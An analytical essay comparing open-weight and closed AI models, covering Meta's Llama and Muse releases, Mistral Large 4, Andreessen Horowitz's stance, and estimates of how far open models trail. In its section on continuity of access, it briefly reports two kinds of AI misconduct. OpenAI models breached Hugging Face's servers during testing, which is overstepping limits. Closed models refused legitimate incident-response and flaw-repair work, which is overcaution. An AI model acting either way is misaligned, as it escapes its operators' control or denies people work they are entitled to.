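# Can open-weight AI models match closed ones? The views of Meta, Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz

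## Zuckerberg's 2024 prediction and how Llama 4 tested it

On 23 July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote that from 2025 "we expect future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry," as quoted in the Digital Trends article *Meta unveils Llama 3.1, its biggest and best open source model yet*. Llama is a family of large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and Meta lets people download it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the leading developers at the time, sold access to their best models but kept the models themselves private. The French developer Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) have also championed openly released models, so the prediction is relevant to their views too.

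A language model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computation up front. Inference, which means running the finished model to get answers, takes a little each time. Anyone can download and run the trained weights of an open-weight model, though the developer usually doesn't release the training data and sometimes restricts use through the licence. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it through a product or a paid interface. The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached by a given date.

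The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, requires open source AI to include the weights, the complete training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta calls Llama open source but does not supply all of this, so Llama is an open-weight family rather than open source in the strict sense.

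People who say that open models can "match" closed ones may mean different things. Some mean that an open model scores as well as the best closed model on the same day. Others mean that open models stay a few months behind without falling further back. A third meaning is that an open model is good enough for a buyer's work, which is all many buyers need, even when a better model appears elsewhere. Whether governments should allow open models is a separate question, and a person can favour allowing them while expecting them always to trail. Zuckerberg's prediction was stronger than all three meanings of "match", because he expected an open model to be the most advanced in the industry.

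### The argument of the letter

Zuckerberg made the prediction in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which accompanied Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. He expected AI to develop as operating systems had. In the early days of high-performance computing, the big technology companies each built a closed version of Unix, and it was hard to imagine advanced software coming from anywhere else. Linux, which anyone could modify, first attracted developers because it was flexible and cheap. It later overtook the closed versions in capability and security too, and most cloud computing and most phones now run on it.

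Zuckerberg based his prediction on Llama's progress. He said that Llama 2, in 2023, was comparable only to an older generation of models behind the frontier, while Llama 3, in 2024, competed with the best models and led in some areas. He expected the next Llama models to lead overall.

Meta's own test results support the first two steps. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reported that the largest Llama 2 model scored 68.9% on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 29.9% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It listed OpenAI's GPT-4 at 86.4% and 67.0%. A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reported 87.3% on MMLU and 89.0% on HumanEval for Meta's 405B model, against 89.9% and 92.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap to the best closed model had shrunk from 17.5 points to 2.6 on MMLU and from 37 points to 3 on HumanEval.

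These figures make the trend look somewhat stronger than it was. The Llama 2 scores come from the base model, before fine-tuning (further training that teaches a model to follow instructions), and exam scores near 90% leave little room for a gap between models. On GPQA, a harder set of science questions, the 405B model scored 51.1% and Claude 59.4%. Still, the 405B model beat both Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4o on a few tests, and the independent developer Simon Willison, in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, also judged it competitive with the two. Meta's description of the model as "frontier-level" was generous but defensible.

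The argument is weak at its third step. A developer can close a gap by copying methods that others have shown to work, but it runs out of methods to copy as it reaches the front. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that the gap moves in cycles. A closed laboratory makes an advance and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both came in the catching-up half of such a cycle. Two months after the letter, OpenAI began the next cycle with o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers.

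Zuckerberg also claimed that developers could run the 405B model on their own infrastructure for roughly half of what GPT-4o cost them. He was comparing a user's running costs, which depend on how busy the user keeps the hardware, with a price that includes OpenAI's margin. Even if the claim is right, it supports the view that open models are good enough for most uses but isn't evidence about whether open or closed models lead.

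Shibu (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*, reported why Zuckerberg wanted Meta to give away such an expensive model. He resented building Meta's services under Apple's rules and did not want to depend on a rival's platform again. He also argued that Meta would lose little by being open. Outside developers would build tools, efficiency improvements and chip optimisations for Llama, and Meta would benefit from them. Competition was so tight that publishing one model would give away no great advantage. And because Meta does not sell access to models, free weights would not undercut its revenue.

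The point about tight competition is hard to reconcile with the prediction. Meta gave up little by publishing Llama's weights while Llama did not lead, but if Llama became the most advanced model in the industry, publishing its weights would give that lead to every competitor.

### Does a model grow the way Linux did?

A programmer who fixes a fault in Linux sends in a patch, the maintainers merge it, and later versions contain the fix. Linux improves through many small contributions like this. Companies pay for much of the work, but each pays for the part it needs, and nobody has to fund the whole system in advance.

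Weights do not accumulate in this way. As All Things Open, a publication on open source, points out, a compiler turns source code directly into software, whereas a model learns its weights from patterns in data. Outsiders cannot patch a line of Llama and send it back. The next, stronger base model comes from another large training run. For the 405B model, that run took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, almost fifty times as many as the largest Llama 2, on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed the Llama Team reported, about 400 trillion operations per second on each chip, this would take a little over two months of continuous work. Touvron and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that such requirements confined the development of these models to "a few players". Meta was Llama's only sponsor and had to decide with every generation whether to pay for it, whereas Linux could lose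 any one of its sponsors and carry on.

The best reply is that contributors can improve Meta's model without paying to train it again. They can write faster inference software, compress the model to fit cheaper hardware, or fine-tune it for medicine or law. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) surveys methods that adjust only a small share of a model's parameters, which makes fine-tuning practical for small teams. Many closed developers permit fine-tuning only case by case, only on older or smaller models, or not at all, according to IBM's *Meta releases new Llama 3.1 models, including highly anticipated 405B parameter variant*.

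The reply is sound, but it mostly supports the claim that open models are good enough. Fine-tuning fits a model to a task and seldom gives it the general ability that a larger training run would. Closed laboratories can also adopt published efficiency techniques. Even some of the Llama community's early successes depended on closed models. According to IBM, Alpaca and Vicuna, two influential models that outsiders built on Llama, relied on training text from larger GPT models. Their makers were transferring capability from closed models, a practice known as distillation.

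### The releases and the licence

Meta's main Llama releases, with their standing against closed models when they came out, were these:

| Release | Date | Parameters | Licence | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 7 to 65 billion | Research only, non-commercial | Competitive with Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7 to 70 billion | Commercial use, with a limit for very large companies | Near GPT-3.5 except in coding; far behind GPT-4 |
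| Llama 3 and 3.1 | April and July 2024 | 8 and 70 billion; 405 billion from July | Commercial use, same limit | The 405B model close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | 109 and 400 billion in total, 17 billion active | Same limit; rights withheld from developers based in the EU | Maverick below GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a public vote |

In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) kept the first models small and trained them on far more text than usual to get the best performance for a given inference budget. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most tests.

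Meta first allowed commercial use of Llama with Llama 2, which it released under its own licence. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s Llama 2 license falls short of open source definition* (2023) reports that companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a special licence from Meta, and that nobody could use Llama 2 to train other language models. Meta later relaxed the ban on training. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey, reports that the Llama 4 licence lets developers use Llama to train other models and distribute them if the models' names start with "Llama". The 700-million limit remained. Meta also withheld rights to its multimodal models (those that take images as well as text), including both Llama 4 models, from people and companies based in the European Union, although Europeans may use products that contain them.

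The Open Source Initiative objected to Llama 2 being called open source in the month it came out. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it argued that an open source licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour, and that Meta's terms restrict both who may use the model commercially and what for. OSI did not dispute that Meta might want to hold off competitors. In February 2025 it repeated the complaint about Llama 3 in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* and also objected to the European exclusion.

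The Llama licence further weakens the Linux analogy. Large technology companies pay many of the engineers who work on Linux, but the licence requires the largest of these companies, which are best able to share the cost of a frontier model, to ask Meta's permission before using Llama.

### Llama 4

Meta released its first models of 2025, the year Zuckerberg had named, on 5 April. *The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, 2025) announced two downloadable models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth, which was still in training. All three use a "mixture of experts", a design that splits much of the network into blocks and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of them. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but activates only 17 billion per token, which reduces the computation needed to run it. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active, and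 was the teacher from which Meta distilled the smaller models.

Maverick was a clear advance on Meta's earlier models. It scored 69.8% on the hardest part of GPQA, compared with 49.0% for the 405B model, while activating about one twenty-fourth as many parameters. But Meta compared it with GPT-4o, which was almost a year old by then, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash, from Google's cheaper line. Meta called Maverick the best multimodal model "in its class" but did not call it the best in the industry.

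That claim had to depend on Behemoth. Meta reported that the model beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several mathematics and science tests, and described the results as state of the art for "non-reasoning models". But *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a report in the newsletter *The Batch*, noted that the early Behemoth fell behind the reasoning models OpenAI o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, was itself an open-weight model. Zuckerberg promised news of a Llama 4 reasoning model within a month, according to Engadget's *Meta introduces Llama 4 with two new AI models available now*, but Meta never released one.

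A dispute over a leaderboard soon followed the launch. On LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Meta advertised a rating of 1417, which put it second behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick that nobody could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena's operators wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters. They published more than 2,000 of the contests, and The Decoder observed in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) that the customised model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

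The downloadable version of Maverick ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on LMArena, Tech Edition reported in *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. A post quoted in the article put it in 32nd place.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, then found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the launch. Choosing the best of many variants inflates the score even if all are equally good, because each rating contains some random error and the highest of 27 will typically be about two standard errors above the true value. Several of them worked at Cohere, a competitor that had its own complaints about LMArena. They also found that LMArena showed open-weight models to voters less often and dropped them more readily, so their evidence does not simply favour closed models.

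Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different models entered for different tests. The Decoder reported the interview in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving on bad terms, but his account agrees with what LMArena had already disclosed.

Llama 4 did better on short tasks in other independent tests. The Decoder described solid results on standard benchmarks and poor ones on long documents. The poor results mattered for Scout because Meta had advertised that it could take in 10 million tokens at once. Meta had trained Scout on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens and relied on its design to handle inputs about forty times longer.

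Behemoth never came out. In May 2025, Nusca's *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that engineers were struggling to improve the model enough and that Meta had put it off to the autumn or later. By July, according to a New York Times report that Analytics India Magazine summarised, Meta had finished training the model, held it back for poor internal performance and stopped testing it. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* offers one reason for the weak results: most of Meta's capital spending was still going to its core business. If so, Meta's reliance on income from other products made Llama easier to underfund as well as cheap to give away. *Life After Llama* reported that Meta's next model, which came a year after Llama 4, was closed.

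Contrary to Zuckerberg's prediction, no Llama model became the most advanced in the industry in 2025, and Meta released no new Llama generation afterwards that could have done so. Llama 4 was not clearly the best open-weight family either, given DeepSeek-R1's results against Behemoth. Zuckerberg's broader expectation that open models would keep competing with closed ones did not depend on Llama, and it still held after Llama declined.

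## Where Meta, Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz stand now

Mistral now makes the boldest claim for open models. Its chief executive says it will catch the American leaders within months. Meta publishes weights again but keeps its strongest model closed. Andreessen Horowitz has mostly argued that governments should leave open models alone, an argument that does not depend on whether those models match closed ones.

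### Meta closes its models, then reopens some

On 30 July 2025, less than four months after Llama 4's release, Zuckerberg published Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short note on AI that surpasses people in every field. He promised to share the benefits of superintelligence as broadly as possible. He also wrote that it would bring new safety risks, and that Meta would have to work hard to reduce them and be "careful about what we choose to open source".

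The sentence left Meta free to publish everything or nothing. In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to*, Nolan (2025) took it as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. She also mentioned a 2024 podcast in which Zuckerberg said a significant change in capabilities could make a model unsafe to release. Zuckerberg had therefore voiced this caution before Llama 4 failed, though less prominently.

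Meta's next model, Muse Spark, was closed. It launched on 8 April 2026 as the first product of Meta Superintelligence Labs, a unit Meta had created the year before under Alexandr Wang. Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that people could use it only in Meta's own apps, apart from a private preview for selected partners. That made it harder to get than competitors' paid models. Muse Spark brought Meta close to the frontier again. It scored 89.5% on the hardest part of the GPQA science test, while the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 92.7% and 94.3%, and it beat all three on a difficult health benchmark.

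Zuckerberg promised at the time that the Muse family would include new open models, as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported. The first, Muse Glimmer, arrived on 10 August. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta distilled from Muse for people to run on their own machines. Meta released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence that sets no limit on the size of the user's company. The same day, Meta said it would publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, a much larger model, within weeks.

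That model appears to be Muse Spark Open, which Meta released on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can run it. The weights would fit at one byte per parameter, filling 816 of the 1,024 gigabytes, but not at two bytes per parameter, a common format for trained weights.

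The licence is more restrictive than Glimmer's. Meta describes "limited commercial terms" that allow "many developers" to use the model for free, which implies that some must pay or ask permission. The announcement does not specify which ones, so it is unclear whether Meta has kept the old Llama threshold of 700 million monthly users. The headline of Chen (2026), *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, is a roughly accurate summary of the release.

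Meta had introduced a stronger model three days earlier. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents two versions, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, as the company's most capable models. Meta offers Muse Wonder through its paid interface for developers and its coding tool, Muse Code, and offers Muse Wonder Full to Muse Code subscribers. Meta listed no download for either. It also calls Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, which makes sense only if Muse Wonder is closed.

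Meta calls Muse Spark Open the "most capable US open-weight model", a more modest claim than the 2024 prediction because it leaves out closed models and Chinese open ones. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, Muse Spark Open scored 6% and the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 scored 40%, according to a chart Mistral published. Mistral is a competitor and chose which tests to show, so the chart doesn't settle how good Meta's model is overall, but it does show that the most capable American open model may still be far behind a Chinese one at a particular job.

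### What changed between 2024 and 2026

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that publishing a model gives away no "massive advantage" and that Meta does not sell access to its models. He has since moved away from both premises.

In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), Zuckerberg still describes AI as extremely competitive and says that others copy innovations within months. But he now draws the opposite lesson from this, that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable", because people always want the most advanced model, or the most advanced at a given cost. He also promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. Meta already has subscribers through Muse Code, so releasing free weights could now undercut its revenue, a problem Zuckerberg once said only closed providers had.

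The two views of competition are compatible if Meta publishes only models it has already surpassed, because releasing an old model gives away little of a two-month lead. Meta did this in October, when it released Muse Spark 1.2 after moving on to version 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Under this policy, Meta's open models will trail its closed ones by design. They could match the frontier only if Meta's closed models led everyone else's by more than the delay before release.

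Zuckerberg's main argument in the essay does not require open weights either. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases without deserving to, but that the courts would become fairer if everyone had one. From this and similar examples he concludes that safety comes from spreading superintelligence widely, so that people and institutions can check each other. A free closed product would also spread it widely, but Meta could change or withdraw that product, whereas it could not take back weights that people had downloaded. Zuckerberg partly addresses concerns about Meta's own power by giving the company's independent directors a say over the safety criteria for releases, and by promising a private mode that Meta cannot see into. Neither measure makes users as independent of Meta as a downloaded model does.

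Zuckerberg still believes open models should be legal. He calls restricting the open ecosystem a mistake and opposes blocking foreign open models. He also wants the best open models in the world to be American, but he does not repeat in the essay the forecast that an open model will lead the whole industry.

In the 2025 note, Zuckerberg gave safety as the reason for Meta's shift to closed models, but safety explains the company's decision to reopen some of them in 2026 less well. In Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks that others discuss. A company with that view can, without contradiction, test its strongest model for longer before releasing weights that it can never recall, and Meta did give Muse Spark Open extra safety training. But if safety were the main obstacle, he would probably treat the specific risks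 as the larger danger.

Competition and revenue explain the pattern better, although the evidence is circumstantial. Zuckerberg mentioned a two-month lead while discussing how America can stay ahead of other countries, not as the reason for closing Muse. Meta's plans for paid computing power give it something to protect, but they do not show that it closed Muse for that reason. Low prices also matter to Meta's strategy. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July, the model still trailed the flagship closed models on a coding measure, and Zuckerberg said that the focus was on strong models "at very low cost", according to Fortune (2026).

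The evidence for why Meta reopened is better. Zuckerberg wrote that it could resume open releases because its new laboratory was now running, which suggests that the pause was partly due to the reorganisation after Llama 4. He also wrote that the United States and its allies should lead in open models, and that foreign laboratories have an advantage because American ones face more restrictions on training data. He probably meant Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open models. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) adds a commercial reason, which is that his essay sets Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta also benefits from the work that outsiders do on open-weight models. Engineers have already adapted Muse Spark Open to chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia.

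### Mistral's flagship becomes open

Mistral has switched between open and closed releases for most of its history. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the company in Paris in April 2023, and its first model, Mistral 7B, was open. Its first flagship, Mistral Large, was closed. Mistral ranked it second only to GPT-4 among models available through a paid interface, according to *Mistral Large*, a summary from the training site DAIR.AI Academy. The company published the weights of the model's successor, Mistral Large 2, in July 2024 but charged for commercial use.

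Mistral's recent releases have been more open. Mistral Large 3, released on 2 December 2025, has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Large 3*. *Mistral 3 update adds four new open models* reported that its license is Apache 2.0. In April 2026 the company published the weights of Medium 3.5, a 128-billion-parameter model that customers can run on four graphics chips, according to heise online's *Mistral AI*.

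Mistral Large 4 is the company's largest model so far, with 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own data centres. The training cluster draws 10 megawatts, about a hundredth of the scale of the site where Meta trained Muse Wonder. Mistral offered a preview through a paid interface on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback on the results.

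Two days after the preview, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told the radio station France Inter that the company was only "a few months" from catching up with the American giants. Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) reported the interview and noted that Mistral had announced a 3-billion-euro funding round in September. Mistral also says it is committed to building the world's most capable models and "releasing them openly", so Mensch is in effect predicting that an open model will match the best closed ones.

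A developer that is six months behind needs six months to reach the leaders' present level, but the leaders will have improved by then. For the forecast to come true, the developer has to improve faster than they do. Mistral improved quickly in October, when Large 4 went from 28% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the preview to 41% in the final version. But Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on the same test, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026). Three weeks of fast progress on one test is also weak evidence about the following months, because Mistral was concentrating on coding and security at the time.

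Mistral's own comparison with human judges also shows a gap. The data company Surge had people compare answers to coding requests without knowing which model wrote each one. They preferred Large 4 to each of the three Chinese open models tested, but preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78% of requests.

Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, based partly on the Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. In its own post, Mistral said Large 4 scored 48% on the index, "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3, and led on Terminal-Bench by 41% to 40%. Nolan instead reported Mistral as saying that the model narrowly beat all other open models on the index and tied with GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench.

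Both results are close enough to call ties. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, which covers a slightly later version of the index, gives equal weight to three tests: changing code in a project, working in a terminal and answering questions about a codebase. The terminal test has 66 tasks, and each model attempts each one three times. If the earlier version was about the same size, a lead of one percentage point on that test is about two successful attempts out of 198. Large 4 has a clearer lead in efficiency, using 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3.

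The index also shows how changing a test can hide progress. Mistral had reported 49.8% for the weaker preview, which is higher than the final model's 48%, but the two scores are probably not comparable. The preview's score is the average of three tests, including DeepSWE, which FrontierCode replaced in the later index.

Mistral claims more about cybersecurity than its evidence supports. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model "on cyber in particular and coding". But in Mistral's own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, Large 4 scores 51%, behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56% and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 57%.

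Across a broader range of tasks, Artificial Analysis gave the preview a score of 38, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). Artificial Analysis also found that the preview cost over four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) called this running cost the model's biggest fault and said the model could not rival Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Maier (2026) reviewed the model after Mistral had published the weights and still called it "mid-pack" in *Le Chonk on the Scales*.

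### The argument from continuity of access

Mistral's second argument for open models holds up even if Mensch is wrong about catching up. In June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks. Customers who had built their work around those models could do nothing about it. Stock told Nolan that "business continuity" was the top request from Mistral's customers in finance, manufacturing and other regulated industries. He argued that nobody can cut off a company's access to a model once it has downloaded the weights.

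A closed model can also refuse a task while it stays online. In July, after OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's servers during testing, the company's engineers tried to respond using Anthropic's models. Those models refused much of the work because it resembled an attack, so the engineers switched to an open model from Z.ai. Mistral reports a similar effect on a test in which models reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it. Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. These scores can help a security team choose a model it can use, but they are weak evidence of which model is more able.

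The argument is good for organisations that can't tolerate an interruption. A bank can use a closed model on ordinary days and keep an open one in reserve, because its emergency model doesn't need to be the best in the world. But "impossible to cut off" is too strong. A trillion-parameter model needs about a terabyte of memory even at one byte per parameter, so many customers will rent the hardware, and its owner can cut them off. A government can also ban the use of a model that it cannot delete. Stock himself warned that Chinese open models might face export controls. If that is a reason to avoid Chinese weights, then downloading a model does not remove all political risk.

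This argument also explains how Mistral can profit from giving its weights away. The company sells hosting, computing power and a service for customising models. Customers who worry about depending on a supplier may be more willing to buy these if they can leave and take the model with them.

### Andreessen Horowitz

Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and does not train frontier models itself. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen argued in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that large companies, start-ups and open source developers should all be free to build AI, with "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever". He added that open source would be valuable even if it did not beat the companies, because students could learn from it and people could use it however little money they had.

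The firm took the same position with the US government. In November 2023 its founders signed a letter with Mensch and LeCun warning President Biden that his executive order on AI could burden small companies and open source developers. In 2024 the firm opposed restrictions on models with widely available weights in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which was studying the issue. Both documents are about what the law should allow, and their arguments would be just as strong if open models stayed a year behind closed ones.

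Andreessen Horowitz addressed parity more directly in its research on business customers, *16 Changes to the Way Enterprises Are Building and Buying Generative AI*, which its investors Sarah Wang and Shangda Xu published in March 2024. Nearly 60% of the AI leaders they interviewed were interested in using more open models, or in switching to them, once fine-tuned open models roughly matched closed ones. Buyers liked the control that open models gave them, but this finding suggests that many did not want to give up much performance for it.

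By 2025 Andreessen Horowitz was focusing more on who makes open models. Martin Casado, one of its partners, told The Economist that a start-up pitching to the firm with an open model had about an 80% chance of using a Chinese one. That figure covers only the minority of start-ups that use open models, and it doesn't measure how those models compare with closed ones.

Andreessen Horowitz has financial interests on both sides of this question. It led Mistral's 385-million-euro funding round in December 2023 and an early round for Black Forest Labs, which publishes the weights of some of its image generators. Marc Andreessen has also been on Meta's board since 2008. But the firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI too, whose main products are closed models. Many of the other start-ups it funds build on models that others have trained, and they benefit from cheap open models whether or not those models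 match the best closed ones.

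## How far open models trail closed ones

In December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on a general measure of ability. Most other estimates from the same year range from four to ten months. The estimates differ largely because researchers tested different things and calculated the gap in different ways.

### How to compute a lag

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the lag for major open models released since May 2024. For each one, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open model's weights came out.

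He needed a consistent scale, so he used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index instead of its main Intelligence Index, whose tests change from one version to the next. Artificial Analysis calculates the Progress Index with item response theory, a statistical method common in educational testing. The method estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so models released years apart can be compared on the same scale.

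TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the Chinese developer put the weights of its flagship model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November 2026. Raschka dates the release to 4 November. The first closed model to reach Kimi's score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had come out on 1 September, 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days.

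Neither model had changed in the meantime. The lag is counted from the date the closed model reached the score, so it grows by a day every day until a better open model is released. It then drops and starts growing again. The lag is therefore shortest at release, and an average over time will be longer.

On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The 93 days measure how long ago a closed model first reached Kimi's level, not how long an open model will take to reach 368, which can't be known until one does.

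Raschka's figures for five large open-weight releases were these:

| Open model | Developer | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, US | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | December 2026 | 175 days |

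When the best open model was released in November 2026, it was about as far behind closed models as Llama 3.1 had been when Zuckerberg made his prediction. The two gaps differ by seven days, which is too little to mean much because a closed developer could erase the difference by launching a week earlier or later. The frontier moved a long way in those two years, and open developers kept pace with it but hardly gained on it.

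The leading open developers are now Chinese. The top American open model is Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December. Meta had claimed that position for Muse Spark Open in October. Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached in June, so it is about six months behind the closed frontier. It is about three months behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Chinese models also lead in use, at least among developers who choose between many suppliers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models. Eight of its ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. These figures leave out traffic that goes directly to ChatGPT or Claude, so they are weak evidence about the whole market.

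### Other estimates

The research group Epoch AI has its own general index, which also combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag between that date and the day in question averaged four months. Because the lag grows between open releases, this daily average should be longer than a lag measured at release.

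Epoch's rule for a match is generous to open models. The researchers recalculated the index many times on random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as a match if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. When they required its best-estimate score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. Open models scored 8 points lower on average, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

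The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag for one leading model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026 and placed about eight months behind the frontier. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, did better in June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

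*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, tested the cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The institute also had the models attack a simulated company network. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

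The gap in cybersecurity had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that the institute measured for open models released between January and September 2025. But the closed models that best matched GLM-5.2 all predated April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances. The institute warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat those advances.

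Later tests suggest that they had not done so quickly. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the most recent closed models. It scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). In October, Epoch AI applied a cybersecurity version of its index to Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 and found it 6 to 7 months behind, at the upper end of the British range (*Open-weight models*).

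### Why faster copying has not closed the gap

SemiAnalysis reached a more optimistic result by measuring the gap differently. Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agentic models that carry out long tasks with tools. For each era, they chose the benchmarks that mattered at the time and measured how long open models took to match the era's first closed model. That time halved with each era.

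The time open developers take to match the first closed model of an era can halve while their average lag stays the same, because closed developers release further models in each era. Suppose open developers take eight months to match the first closed model of one era and two months to match its successor. In the next era, they take four months and six months. The time to match the first model has halved, but the average lag is five months in both eras.

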